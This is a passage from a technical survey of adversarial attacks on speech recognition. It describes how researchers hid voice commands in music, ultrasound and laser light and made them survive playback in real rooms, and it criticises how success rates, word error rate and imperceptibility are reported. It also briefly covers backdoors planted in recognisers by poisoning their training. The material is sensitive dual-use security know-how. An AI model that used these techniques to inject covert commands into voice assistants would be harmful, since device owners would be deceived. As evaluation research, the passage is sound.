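They consider transmission through the air or a telephone network harder for an attack to survive than MP3 compression. In their table of 18 attacks, nine have results only for files, eight for the air, and one, Kenansville, for a telephone network. The count is approximate because the table lists the white-box version of Hidden Voice Commands as file-only, although Carlini and colleagues also tested it through the air.

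An attack that succeeds on a file does not carry over to the other paths, partly because attackers such as Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that works, so losing even a little of it can make the attack fail.

Each path also removes particular parts of the signal. Telephone speech at 8,000 samples a second contains nothing above 4,000 Hz, so a perturbation that relies on higher frequencies loses them. MP3 compression saves most of its space on sounds masked by louder ones, so it is most likely to damage a perturbation that an attacker has hidden under louder sounds.

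### The room impulse response

When a loudspeaker plays a single very short click, the microphone records the click followed by its echoes. This recording is the room impulse response, h. Every sample of a longer sound acts like a small click with its own echoes, and the microphone receives the sum of them all:

x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m), summed over m = n − M + 1, …, n

where M is the length of the response in samples. This operation is called convolution and is written x * h. The response depends on the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the walls, the furniture and the people present, so an attacker cannot know it exactly in advance.

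Suppose the only echo comes from one wall, has half the amplitude of the direct sound and travels about 3.4 metres further. It arrives 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second, so

x_h(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 160)

Suppose an echo reaches the microphone 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. A steady 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly ten cycles in that time, so the echo adds to the tone and raises its amplitude by half. At 1,050 Hz the echo arrives half a cycle out of step and cuts the amplitude by half. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies the echo strengthens and weakens. A real room has thousands of echoes. Acousticians measure how long they last by the reverberation time T₆₀, the time the sound level takes to drop by 60 dB after the source stops.

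Convolution with a room's impulse response h acts on the speech x and the perturbation δ in the same way, since (x + δ) * h = x * h + δ * h. But a recogniser can tolerate considerable change in ordinary speech, while a perturbation may depend on details that the echoes destroy. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured both effects on Lingvo, a recogniser based on Listen, Attend and Spell. In simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%. Targeted examples that had always worked when given to Lingvo directly as files, including some made with Carlini and Wagner's method, never worked in these rooms.

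### Averaging over many rooms

An attacker who does not know the room can look for a perturbation that works in most rooms, by minimising the average of

ℓ(f((x + δ) * h + w), t)

over many room responses h and random noises w. In practice, the program draws a new room, and often new noise, every step or every few steps. The derivative of x_h(n) with respect to the sample x(m) is simply h(n − m), so the program can place the room in front of the recogniser as an extra network layer and compute the gradient through both.

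The method comes from image research, where Athalye and colleagues used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

The room responses can come from a simulator or from recordings. Simulators usually assume an empty, box-shaped room and calculate the echoes from its dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. *Whispering Under the Eaves* uses 615 responses measured in real places. Both approaches account for echoes and added noise, but not for the distortion of a small loudspeaker at high volume or the noise suppression inside a phone, neither of which is a convolution.

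### CommanderSong through the air

To adapt CommanderSong for playback, Yuan and colleagues added noise to the song during optimisation instead of modelling the room. They first obtained this noise by playing several songs in a quiet room and comparing the recordings with the originals. This tied the result to one loudspeaker and one microphone, so they switched to random noise. They left out background noise that changes, partly because recognisers often miss genuine commands in a noisy restaurant too.

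The test took place in a meeting room measuring 16 by 8 by 4 metres. A loudspeaker played the songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S, and the researchers passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi.

| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment command | Phone call command |
|---|---|---|
| JBL portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.7 dB | 1.3 dB |

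Yuan and colleagues report 96% in their introduction, which is the best of six results that average 78%. As in the file test, the rates seem to be shares of words rather than whole commands. Yuan and colleagues don't say how many times they played each song.

The perturbation had to be much louder than for files, where the ratio of the song's power to the perturbation's was at least 14 dB. At 1.7 dB, the song has only about one and a half times the power of the perturbation.

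Yuan and colleagues uploaded a clip containing "open the door" to YouTube and played it from a desktop loudspeaker. A commercial voice-input app on a phone up to half a metre away transcribed the command correctly. YouTube compresses uploaded sound, so the command remained recognisable after both compression and playback through the air, but the test used only one clip with a short command.

### Yakura and Sakuma's test on DeepSpeech

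Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples for DeepSpeech had failed after playback through a speaker. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, made the attack work with three additions. They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which playback distorted less. They also averaged the loss over room responses drawn from a set of 615 recordings and added random noise.

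"Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack" describes attacks that hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. A portable loudspeaker played each example ten times in a meeting room, about half a metre from the microphone. In a second test, a radio in the same room received the example as an FM broadcast. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, DeepSpeech transcribed at least one example exactly every time in both tests. The signal-to-noise ratios of these examples ranged from 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the cello suite to 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the song.

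The 100% success rate applies only to versions selected for never failing. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works nine times out of ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 plays in a row, so some of the selected versions may be less reliable than they look. They do not report testing the selected versions again. An attacker without access to the room would have to choose a version without knowing which ones work there.

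They also tested the three additions separately, with "hello world" as the target. No single addition was enough. The frequency limit and the noise worked together, but only at a music-to-perturbation ratio of about −4 dB, where the perturbation is about two and a half times as powerful as the music. Including the room responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for the cello suite and 11.8 dB for the song, which reduced the perturbation's power relative to the music by a factor of more than 20.

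### Simulated rooms and real ones

Yakura and Sakuma used phrases of two or three words. Qin and colleagues attempted full sentences, optimising their adversarial examples over 1,000 simulated rooms. In 100 new rooms drawn from the same distribution, between 63% and 65% of the examples were transcribed exactly as the target sentence. The rate fell to 50% when the researchers also used masking to make the perturbation harder to hear. The recogniser, Lingvo, transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly in these rooms, but that speech had not been optimised for such rooms as the adversarial examples had.

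These rates are for simulations. Qin and colleagues write in their conclusion that the examples do not fully work when played in a real room, and they give no success rate for real playback.

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) made examples with a similar method and tested them in real rooms. They attacked Kaldi, simulating box-shaped rooms with sides up to 15 metres and reverberation times up to a second. They made 20 examples for each condition, discarded any that exceeded the range of the audio format, and played the rest five times each. The table gives results for examples hidden in speech. Word error rate is again measured against the target text, so lower is better for the attacker.

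| Place | Word error rate | Fully successful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, T₆₀ = 0.42 s | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, T₆₀ = 0.65 s | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 40.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room, loudspeaker under a table | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 55.3% | 1 of 20 |
| Meeting room, loudspeaker under a table | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 74.0% | 1 of 20 |
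| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use such examples in any room without knowing anything about it, but the table supports only the weaker claim that a few examples work in some unfamiliar rooms. They argue, correctly, that an attacker needs only one success and can compute many candidates. However, the attacker also has to know which candidate will work in a given room, and the published counts don't show whether the same examples succeeded in every room.

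An attack can have a higher word error rate and still produce more full successes. All the examples in the table used simulated responses of 8,192 samples, or about half a second at 16,000 samples a second. Using responses of only 512 samples raised the error rate in the less reverberant laboratory setting from 33% to 42%, but it also raised the number of fully successful examples from two to five out of 20.

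The same conflict affects the study's most surprising finding, that examples made for rooms in general had lower error rates than examples adapted to the laboratory, whether the audio was speech, music or birdsong. Schönherr and colleagues say that a real attack succeeds only if the recogniser transcribes the whole target correctly, and by that standard each method succeeded with six of 60 examples. The simulated rooms used for the adapted examples also differed slightly from the laboratory, because their ceilings were at least 3 metres high and the laboratory's is about 2.8 metres.

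They also varied the distance from 1 to 6 metres. Error rates generally rose with distance, but not steadily, and for examples without masking they fell again at the larger distances. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also optimises over randomly sampled room responses. It mentions an earlier attack that worked at up to 6 metres without a line of sight. A maximum distance shows that an attack can work that far away, but not how often it does.

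### Ultrasound and laser light

Some attackers exploit the microphone instead of the recogniser. An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure s, but a real one adds a small squared term:

output = A · s + B · s²

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this flaw to send spoken commands as ultrasound, which people can't hear. They varied the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with the speech signal m, much as an AM radio station varies its radio wave. If the strength of the tone is 1 + m, the squared term contains

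(1 + m)² / 2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2

along with components at even higher frequencies. The speech m thus reappears at ordinary frequencies inside the microphone. The device's filter against ultrasound comes later in the circuit and lets it through.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 products with an average background noise of 55 dB and counted a success only if the transcript matched the command exactly. The iPhones all ran Siri, but the maximum distance at which a command worked ranged from 4 centimetres on one model to 175 centimetres on another, and on a third model no command worked at any distance. The hardware seems to matter more than the recogniser. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by Song and Mittal, reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*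 (2019), an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers later reached 7.6 metres.

A laser can carry a command much further than sound can. *Light Commands* (Sugawara et al., 2020) showed that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. An attacker can therefore vary a laser's brightness to match the waveform of a recorded command, and the microphone will output that command. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone but can work through a closed window.

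A laser attack counted as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands correctly in three consecutive attempts. Only two smart speakers met this standard at the greatest distance, 110 metres, which was the full length of the corridor. With a stronger laser in a 50-metre corridor, most smart speakers responded over the whole length, while phones and tablets responded only at 5 to 20 metres.

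These sounds and light beams may not be adversarial examples. Schönherr and colleagues say the ultrasound attacks are not. Abdullah and colleagues include both kinds in their table of attacks on voice systems, but put attacks on the microphone hardware in a miscellaneous category.

Whether the attack fits the definition depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the sound in the room, the attack fits, because a person there hears no speech but the recogniser transcribes a command. If the input is the list of samples x that the microphone delivers, the recogniser has made no mistake, because x contains a spoken command that a person listening to the recording would transcribe the same way. With CommanderSong, by contrast, a person listening to the recording would still hear a song.

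The second reading is more useful for evaluating recognisers. A more accurate recogniser would probably transcribe more ultrasonic commands correctly, so counting these attacks as recognition errors would penalise it for its accuracy. The fix is also mainly in hardware, such as a microphone that suppresses ultrasound before converting sound to an electrical signal.

The recogniser still has some effect on how much laser power an attack needs. Sugawara and colleagues tested one Facebook Portal with two assistants that used the same microphone. Commands to Facebook's own assistant needed six times as much power as commands to Alexa. The difference probably comes from how well each recogniser handles a weak or distorted recording, which also affects ordinary users.

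### Tests on current recognisers

Researchers have since played attacks to newer models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a loudspeaker played 100 altered utterances by three speakers to smartphones indoors, at a fixed volume and with each phone facing the loudspeaker. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played and recorded in the same way, so playback alone caused few errors. The attack aimed to produce any wrong transcript, so this result cannot be compared with the command rates for CommanderSong. The paper leaves other rooms, distances, volumes and noise levels to future work.

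*GhostWord* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.5% on the multilingual recogniser MMS, with the loudspeaker about 1.5 metres from the microphone in a small office with ordinary background noise. The attack is a backdoor. The attacker first poisons the model's training and later plays a trigger sound to change a chosen word, so the trigger is not strictly an adversarial example. In the physical test, the researchers timed the trigger to match the speech, as in their digital experiments. This timing would be harder to achieve with a person who speaks freely.

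*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes using adversarial music to attack systems that translate speech. During optimisation, the researchers sometimes passed the music through a room response and always mixed in recorded human speech, so that the attack would work while people were talking. They tested it with a consumer loudspeaker, a consumer microphone and an iPhone 12.

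In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) notes that people can typically hear over-the-air attacks and examines how attempts to make them less noticeable affect their success.

### What a physical test has to state

A success rate through the air applies to a particular arrangement of equipment in a particular place. Readers need at least the following details to interpret it:

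- Distance and direction: the distance between loudspeaker and microphone, the angle, and whether anything stands between them.
- Room: its dimensions and reverberation time. A soundproof studio, such as the one in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a data set of attacks on speaker recognition, helps to isolate the effect of the equipment but cannot show how an attack would do in a living room.
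- Loudspeaker and microphone: the models, the playback volume, and whether the attacker used the same equipment while preparing the attack.
- Background noise: its level in decibels and its kind, since a fan and a conversation disturb a recogniser differently.
- Unaltered audio: the error rate when the same equipment plays the original recording.
- Number of plays: how often each example was played, how many plays had to succeed, and whether the researchers chose the example before or after hearing the results.

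The number of times an example is played affects whether it counts as a success. The table shows the probability that an example succeeds under four rules, assuming each play succeeds independently with a probability of 50% or 90%. Schönherr and colleagues do not state their rule, but their wording suggests that one perfect transcript was enough.

| Rule | Source | Works on 50% of plays | Works on 90% of plays |
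|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | Schönherr and colleagues, probably | 97% | over 99.9% |
| At least two of five | Sun and colleagues | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Three in a row, for one command | Sugawara and colleagues | 12.5% | 73% |
| Ten out of ten | Yakura and Sakuma, for their 100% examples | 0.1% | 35% |

An example that fails on every second play would almost certainly count as a success under the first rule, but almost never under the last.

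## Counting success against the recogniser

The rule for judging each transcript can change a success rate as much as the rule for repeated plays. Researchers judge transcripts by many different rules but often report the results under the same name, "attack success rate".

### One set of outputs under different rules

Suppose five people each say "please read me the latest news", and an attacker alters the recordings to make the recogniser output the target sentence "open the front door". Without the attack, the recogniser transcribes every recording correctly except recording 4, where it outputs "late" instead of "latest". The table shows five invented outputs under attack. When the attack works, the word error rate (WER) is low against the target and high against the spoken sentence.

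| Recording | Output under attack | WER against target | WER against spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the front door | 0% | 83% |
| 2 | please open the front door | 25% | 67% |
| 3 | open the front store | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | please read me the late news | 125% | 17% |
| 5 | please read me the latest news | 125% | 0% |

Assume also that "open the front door" was the recogniser's second choice for recording 3. The same five outputs then give the following results.

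| Goal | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Output equals the target | 20% |
| Targeted | Output contains the target | 40% |
| Targeted | One of the top few transcripts contains the target | 60% |
| Targeted | Share of target words at their intended positions | 35% |
| Targeted | Mean WER against the target | 60% |
| Untargeted | Output differs from the spoken sentence | 80% |
| Untargeted | Output differs from the output without the attack | 60% |
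| Untargeted | Output is wrong, among recordings that were right before | 75% |
| Untargeted | WER above 50% | 60% |
| Untargeted | WER above 75% | 40% |
| Untargeted | Mean WER | 50% |
| Untargeted | Mean rise in WER | 47 points |

Leaving aside the averages, the targeted success rate is anywhere from 20% to 60% and the untargeted one from 40% to 80%.

The right rule depends on what the attacker wants. A voice assistant would probably act on recording 2, so exact match underestimates its danger. But an assistant normally acts only on its top transcript, so accepting any of the top few, as Chen and colleagues did in 2021, overestimates the danger of recording 3. The mean WER against the target is hard to interpret on its own because it combines near misses with recordings on which the attack had no useful effect.

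*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) uses three rules for counting success. The attacker plays a sound of about one second, trained for one of three goals, before someone speaks. The table compares these rules with those in other recent papers.

| Paper | Attacker's goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a fixed transcript | exact match |
| Liu and colleagues | a chosen phrase before the normal transcript | output begins with the phrase |
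| Liu and colleagues | general damage | mean WER |
| Protopopov | a fixed transcript | exact match, WER and phoneme error rate against the target |
| *GhostWord* | one changed word | target word at its intended position |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | general damage | WER, and share of recordings whose WER rises by a set amount |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | general damage | WER for English, character error rate for Chinese |

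Checking only the start of the output misses changes to the rest, so Liu and colleagues also remove the chosen phrase and compute the WER of the remaining text against the recogniser's normal transcript. The phrase "Give me a wrong answer" appeared at the start in 99.9% of cases on one of Meta's Omnilingual models and in 98.0% on Whisper large-v3-turbo. The remaining text had a WER of 2% on the Omnilingual model but 21% on Whisper, so the attack on Whisper would be much easier to notice.

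Exact match gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. Protopopov played each of eight attacks on wav2vec 2.0 through a loudspeaker ten times. One attack never produced the exact target but had a WER of 44% and a phoneme error rate of 13%. Another, made without simulated rooms, also scored 0%, with a WER of 86% and a phoneme error rate of 94%. The first was much closer to working, and a version of it that took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one hour succeeded 40% of the time. That version's WER was only 9%, so most of its failed plays must have been nearly right. The 40% is four out of ten plays of a single audio file, so it does not estimate how often the method would work on new targets.

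*GhostWord* gives partial credit by checking each target word at its position, so it can compare an attack on one word with attacks on a whole sentence. But the position requirement can be too strict. Recording 2 contains the entire target command but scores zero because "please" shifts every word by one place.

For untargeted attacks, Zhan and colleagues count a success when the WER exceeds a threshold, but they don't recommend a value. The choice of threshold can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. In the strongest setting of *Hearing the Unspoken*, 76.5% of recordings had a WER at least 10 percentage points above normal, but only 14.6% were at least 100 points above normal.

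### What word error rate misses

The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021) calls WER an "intuitive and effective" measure of attacks. WER is a reasonable measure of how much text someone would have to correct, but a weaker measure of whether an attack achieved anything.

Inserted words can push the WER far above 100%. If someone says "turn it off" and the output is nine unrelated words, three substitutions and six insertions give a WER of 300%. A few such outputs can dominate an average. One transcript with a WER of 500% and four perfect ones have a mean of 100%, the same as five empty transcripts.

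Liu and colleagues report a mean WER of 118% for their untargeted attack. The WER was between 99.7% and 103.4% on the six Whisper models, and 151% and 181% on two Omnilingual models, which must have inserted many words. The Whisper figures could come from empty transcripts, wrong sentences of about the right length, or a mixture of the two. Capping the WER at 100%, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids extreme values but hides the difference between a recogniser that outputs nothing and one that outputs words nobody spoke.

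WER also ignores meaning, so leaving "not" out of "do not open the door" costs the same 20% as leaving out "the".

The character error rate does not solve this problem. It suits languages such as Chinese, which do not separate words with spaces, and it penalises small spelling differences less. In recording 4, "late" for "latest" is one wrong word in six but only two missing characters in 30, or 7%. However, the character error rate also counts "now" for "not" as one wrong character, even if the meaning changes a lot.

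An alternative is to score only the words that the attacker wants to change. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) does this for a backdoor attack in which a particular person's voice causes the recogniser to change the meaning of what they say. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time by this rule, compared with 90.2% for a version that suppresses the transcript. The rule ignores errors elsewhere in the sentence, so a reader also needs the ordinary WER. The backdoor raised WER on normal LibriSpeech recordings from 3.5% to 6.3%.

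Researchers can also ask people, an embedding model or a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Carlini and colleagues used human judgement to check whether listeners understood their hidden commands. Automatic judges are cheaper, but they return a score, so researchers have to choose a threshold for success. Outside speech, *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) normally counts an attack as successful if a language model rates the similarity of the output and the target text above 0.5. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the paper's attack had an average success rate of 19%, and two rival attacks had 11%. The ranking was the same at every threshold tested, but the success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

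The judge introduces its own errors. *Hearing the Unspoken* notes that language models are inconsistent evaluators and sensitive to prompt wording. An embedding model might also rate "open the door" and "do not open the door" as similar because they share most of their words. A meaning-based score can therefore supplement WER, but for short commands, checking whether the system would carry out the command is safer.

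### Which recordings count

A success rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine three kinds of input, counts only cases the model got right before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes do not inflate the result. In the invented example, this rule excludes recording 4 and gives three successes out of four.

When the recordings are whole sentences, testing only those that the recogniser transcribes perfectly leaves too many short and clearly spoken ones. Suppose a recogniser gets each word right with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. It then transcribes 90% of five-word sentences perfectly but only 67% of 20-word sentences. Comparing each output under attack with the recogniser's normal output for the same recording keeps all the recordings and avoids counting the recogniser's existing mistakes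 as attack successes.

Some attacks need recordings of a minimum length. LibriSpeech's clean test set has 2,620 recordings, but *Hearing the Unspoken* could use only those long enough for the prefix, the delay and a three-second perturbation. This left between 859 and 1,850, so the results for different prefixes come from different sets of recordings.

The choice of models can affect an average in the same way. Liu and colleagues' average success rate of 97.6% for placing a phrase at the start covers all 13 models they tested. Their 93.4% for replacing the whole transcript covers only the eight encoder-decoder models and leaves out the five that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a universal perturbation never made a CTC model output "thank you", so the 93.4% comes from the kind of model on which this attack is most likely to work.

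An attacker may also make several candidates for each command. A success rate such as the 98% for Devil's Whisper counts commands with at least one working example, however many other candidates failed. Playing an example repeatedly raises a similar problem. Zhan and colleagues point out that an example that worked once in 100 plays and one that worked ten times may both be reported as successful attacks.

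### Averaging over words or over recordings

Let Eᵢ be the number of word errors in recording i, Nᵢ the number of words in its reference, and n the number of recordings. The corpus WER pools all the words:

Σ Eᵢ / Σ Nᵢ, with both sums over i = 1, …, n

The sentence mean gives each recording the same weight:

(1/n) · Σ (Eᵢ / Nᵢ)

If a five-word recording has five errors and a 20-word recording has two, the corpus word error rate (WER) is 7/25, or 28%, while the mean of the two recordings' WERs is 55%.

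*Hearing the Unspoken* gives enough detail to show how much this matters in practice. All the figures in the table are for one attack on the same 1,850 LibriSpeech recordings.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Corpus WER | 35.6% |
| Sentence mean | 49.6% |
| Median rise in WER | 33 points |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 10 points | 76.5% |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 100 points | 14.6% |

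The sentence mean is higher because the perturbation always lasts three seconds, so it covers a larger share of a short recording. The median WER was 93.3% for recordings of six to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. Without an attack, the two averages differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The corpus WER is more useful for estimating how much of a long archive an attack would ruin. The sentence mean is more informative for separate voice commands, where each utterance matters equally. Its 95% confidence interval, 47.3% to 51.9%, covers the variation between recordings but not between training runs, because the researchers trained with only one random seed.

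### Comparisons without an attack

The clean WER is the minimum control for an untargeted attack. Adding random noise of equal power tests whether the perturbation does more than mask the speech. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, white noise with the same power and duration as the attack changed the WER by no more than 0.2 points, so loudness alone cannot explain the 35.6%. The noise control matters most for loud perturbations, because loud noise causes many errors by itself.

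A random clip of the same length is a better comparison for an attack sound played before the speech, since any extra audio might confuse the recogniser. Wong and Shen use random snippets this way for their attack on Whisper.

An attack that processes the whole recording needs a further control, because the processing itself could cause errors. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* converts speech into a learned representation and back into sound. When the researchers kept this conversion but removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings and 75.43% for the full attack. The conversion therefore explains about two of the roughly 71 percentage points that the attack added.

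Controls can also reveal mistakes in an experiment. The same paper tests AudioPure, a program meant to remove perturbations, on Chinese speech. It lists a character error rate of 27.67% without an attack but 5.96% with an attack designed to silence Whisper. An attack should not make speech so much easier to transcribe, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

For a targeted attack, the equivalent control measures how often the target appears by chance. In *You Are the Trigger*, the attack scored 35.0%, while a model without the backdoor scored 3.4% on the targeted speaker under the same rule. *GhostWord* avoids chance successes in its comparison attacks by using a target sentence that contains "quantum cinnamon velvet zephyr cobalt", words that do not occur together naturally in the test data.

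### Length and choice of phrase

Whether long recordings are easier to attack than short ones depends on the rule for counting success. With a 2% chance of error per word, a third of 20-word sentences would contain an error without any attack, so a rule that accepts any error makes long recordings easier to attack. A threshold on the WER makes short ones easier if the perturbation has a fixed length. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, a two-second prefix raised the WER by at least 10 points for 91.2% of LibriSpeech recordings with six to 15 words, but for only 74.9% of longer ones.

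Clip length may also explain part of the difference between collections. The generator trained on LibriSpeech caused a median WER rise of 33 points on that collection and 183 points on Common Voice. Common Voice clips last 5.3 seconds on average and LibriSpeech's training recordings 12.7, so three seconds of perturbation cover more than half of a typical Common Voice clip and about a quarter of a typical LibriSpeech recording. Length does not explain the whole difference, because a two-second prefix also raised the WER by at least 10 points on 95.7% of the Common Voice clips with more than 15 words. Even without an attack, the recogniser is much worse on Common Voice, with a WER of about 26%.

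A longer target has more words the recogniser can get wrong, so an exact match is harder. Each error adds less to the WER, though: one wrong word gives a WER of 50% for a two-word target but only 10% for a ten-word one. Common phrases and targets that resemble the original sentence are easier to produce than random text. An average over a few hand-picked phrases therefore may not apply to others.

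Changing the target phrases between experiments makes it harder to isolate the effect of other changes. Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of 93.4% on audio files with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Through a loudspeaker they reported 89.5%, but with three shorter targets: "Disable the alarm", "You're fired" and "Make a purchase". The drop is only about four points, but it understates the effect of playback if the shorter phrases were easier targets. Testing the same phrases under both conditions would isolate that effect.

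### Computing time

An attack that needs a day of computation for each recording is a different threat from one that needs seconds, even if both always succeed. Abdullah and colleagues list 18 attacks in a table but give computation times for only five, ranging from seconds to 32 hours.

The five times listed in the table do not all measure the same thing. The 18 hours for Yakura and Sakuma's attack match the time they spent playing candidate versions in a room. The table lists 32 hours for the black-box version of Hidden Voice Commands, but Carlini and colleagues needed that time for their white-box attack on Sphinx. The table also omits at least one reported time, Carlini and Wagner's figure of about an hour per example for DeepSpeech.

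Some recent papers give more detail about running time. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports about 10 seconds per recording on one graphics card, or 2.8 hours for 999 recordings. Protopopov's eight attacks took between 0.3 and 11.5 hours each. The slowest was the most successful, so quoting the shortest time with the best success rate would be misleading.

Attacks being compared should also get similar amounts of computation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* allowed every iterative attack 50 steps, but each step of its own attack also computes gradients through a vocoder, so its 50 steps probably took longer than those of the simpler attacks. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which attacks programs that clean up speech, instead fixed the time at about an hour per attack, enough for 20,000 steps on the faster models and 5,000 on the slowest. The researchers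 chose equal time because a model that takes longer to attack has a practical advantage, which equal steps would hide. But results under a time limit depend on the graphics card and on how efficient the code is.

Attacks that train a generator or a universal perturbation require most of their computation before use. The generator in *Hearing the Unspoken* took about 15.5 hours to train on an A100 and then about 0.66 seconds to produce each perturbation. Compared with an attack that needs no training and takes 10 seconds per recording on equally fast hardware, it would save computing time only after about 6,000 recordings. For a single recording, an attacker would be better off with the 10-second attack, but only the generator could produce a perturbation while someone was still speaking.

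## Measuring what a listener notices

The success rates in the previous section describe only what the recogniser outputs. An adversarial example also has to get past a listener. Researchers often call audio that does this "imperceptible", but they use the word for three different claims:

- No audible difference: people cannot tell the altered recording from the original.
- No audible command: people may notice something odd, such as a hiss, but do not hear the hidden words.
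- Clear original words: people still understand what the speaker said.

Asking people to transcribe a recording does not show whether they can hear the perturbation. If a hidden command were added to a radio interview as a constant hiss, every listener would notice the hiss but could still easily follow the interview and write it down.

Abdullah and colleagues sort attack audio into clean, noise and inaudible. Each kind depends on different claims.

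| Kind of attack audio | Example | No audible difference | No audible command | Clear original words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: an ordinary recording with a hidden command | CommanderSong | desirable | necessary | necessary if the recording contains words |
| Noise: a command distorted until it sounds like noise | Hidden Voice Commands | impossible, since people hear the noise | necessary | no original words |
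| Inaudible: a command sent as ultrasound | DolphinAttack | people hear no sound at all | necessary | no original words |

In this scheme, "inaudible" describes the whole attack sound. An inaudible perturbation, by contrast, is part of a recording that people do hear.

An untargeted attack aims only to make the recogniser's transcript wrong, so it has no command to hide. Someone who wants to keep a recogniser from transcribing a phone call mainly needs the other person to understand the words, and can accept some hiss. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) explicitly aims for audio that the recogniser gets wrong but human transcribers still transcribe correctly.

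### Norms, SNR and relative loudness

Four measures of a perturbation's size are common. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one sample:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ(t)|

The Euclidean norm combines all the changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ(t)²)

One can compute the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared sample:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ))

The relative loudness that Carlini and Wagner used compares peaks instead, with the perturbation on top:

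dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ(t)| / max |x(t)|)

A quieter perturbation therefore has a higher SNR but a more negative relative loudness. (Carlini and Wagner print their formula without absolute values, although a negative sample has no logarithm. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) includes them.)

The maximum and Euclidean norms are hard to interpret without the recording. *WaveGuard* (2021) lists maximum norms of 400 for one attack by Qin and colleagues and 100 for Carlini and Wagner's. A perturbation that peaks at 400 has a relative loudness of −34 dB in a recording that peaks at 20,000, but −20 dB in one that peaks at 4,000. If a program rescales 16-bit samples to between −1 and 1, a maximum norm of 400 becomes about 0.012. The Euclidean norm also grows with the length of the recording, even if the perturbation sounds equally loud throughout.

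Suppose a one-second recording of speech has a peak of 20,000 and an RMS value of 2,000, and the perturbation has a peak of 200 and an RMS value of 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | largest change | 200 |
| Euclidean norm | 100 × √16,000 | about 12,650 |
| Relative loudness | 20 log₁₀(200 / 20,000) | −40 dB |
| SNR | 20 log₁₀(2,000 / 100) | 26 dB |

The relative loudness (−40 dB) and the SNR differ by 14 dB in magnitude because the speech has sharper peaks than the perturbation. The speech's peak is ten times its RMS value, or 20 dB higher, while the perturbation's peak is twice its RMS value, or 6 dB higher. The SNR is therefore 40 − 20 + 6 = 26 dB. Converting one measure into the other requires both peak-to-RMS ratios, which papers rarely report.

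### Two scales in one column

Surveys have nevertheless treated the two measures as one. In Chen and colleagues' table of attacks, the column headed "SNR(dB)" lists −15 to −45 for Carlini and Wagner and 15.88 to 21.76 for Schönherr and colleagues. The negative figures are the 95% interval of Carlini and Wagner's relative loudness. As an SNR, −45 dB would mean that the perturbation had about 30,000 times the power of the speech. A reader can't tell from the sign alone which measure applies, because SNR is also negative when the perturbation is more powerful than the recording. Another row in the column runs from −2.9 to 17.3.

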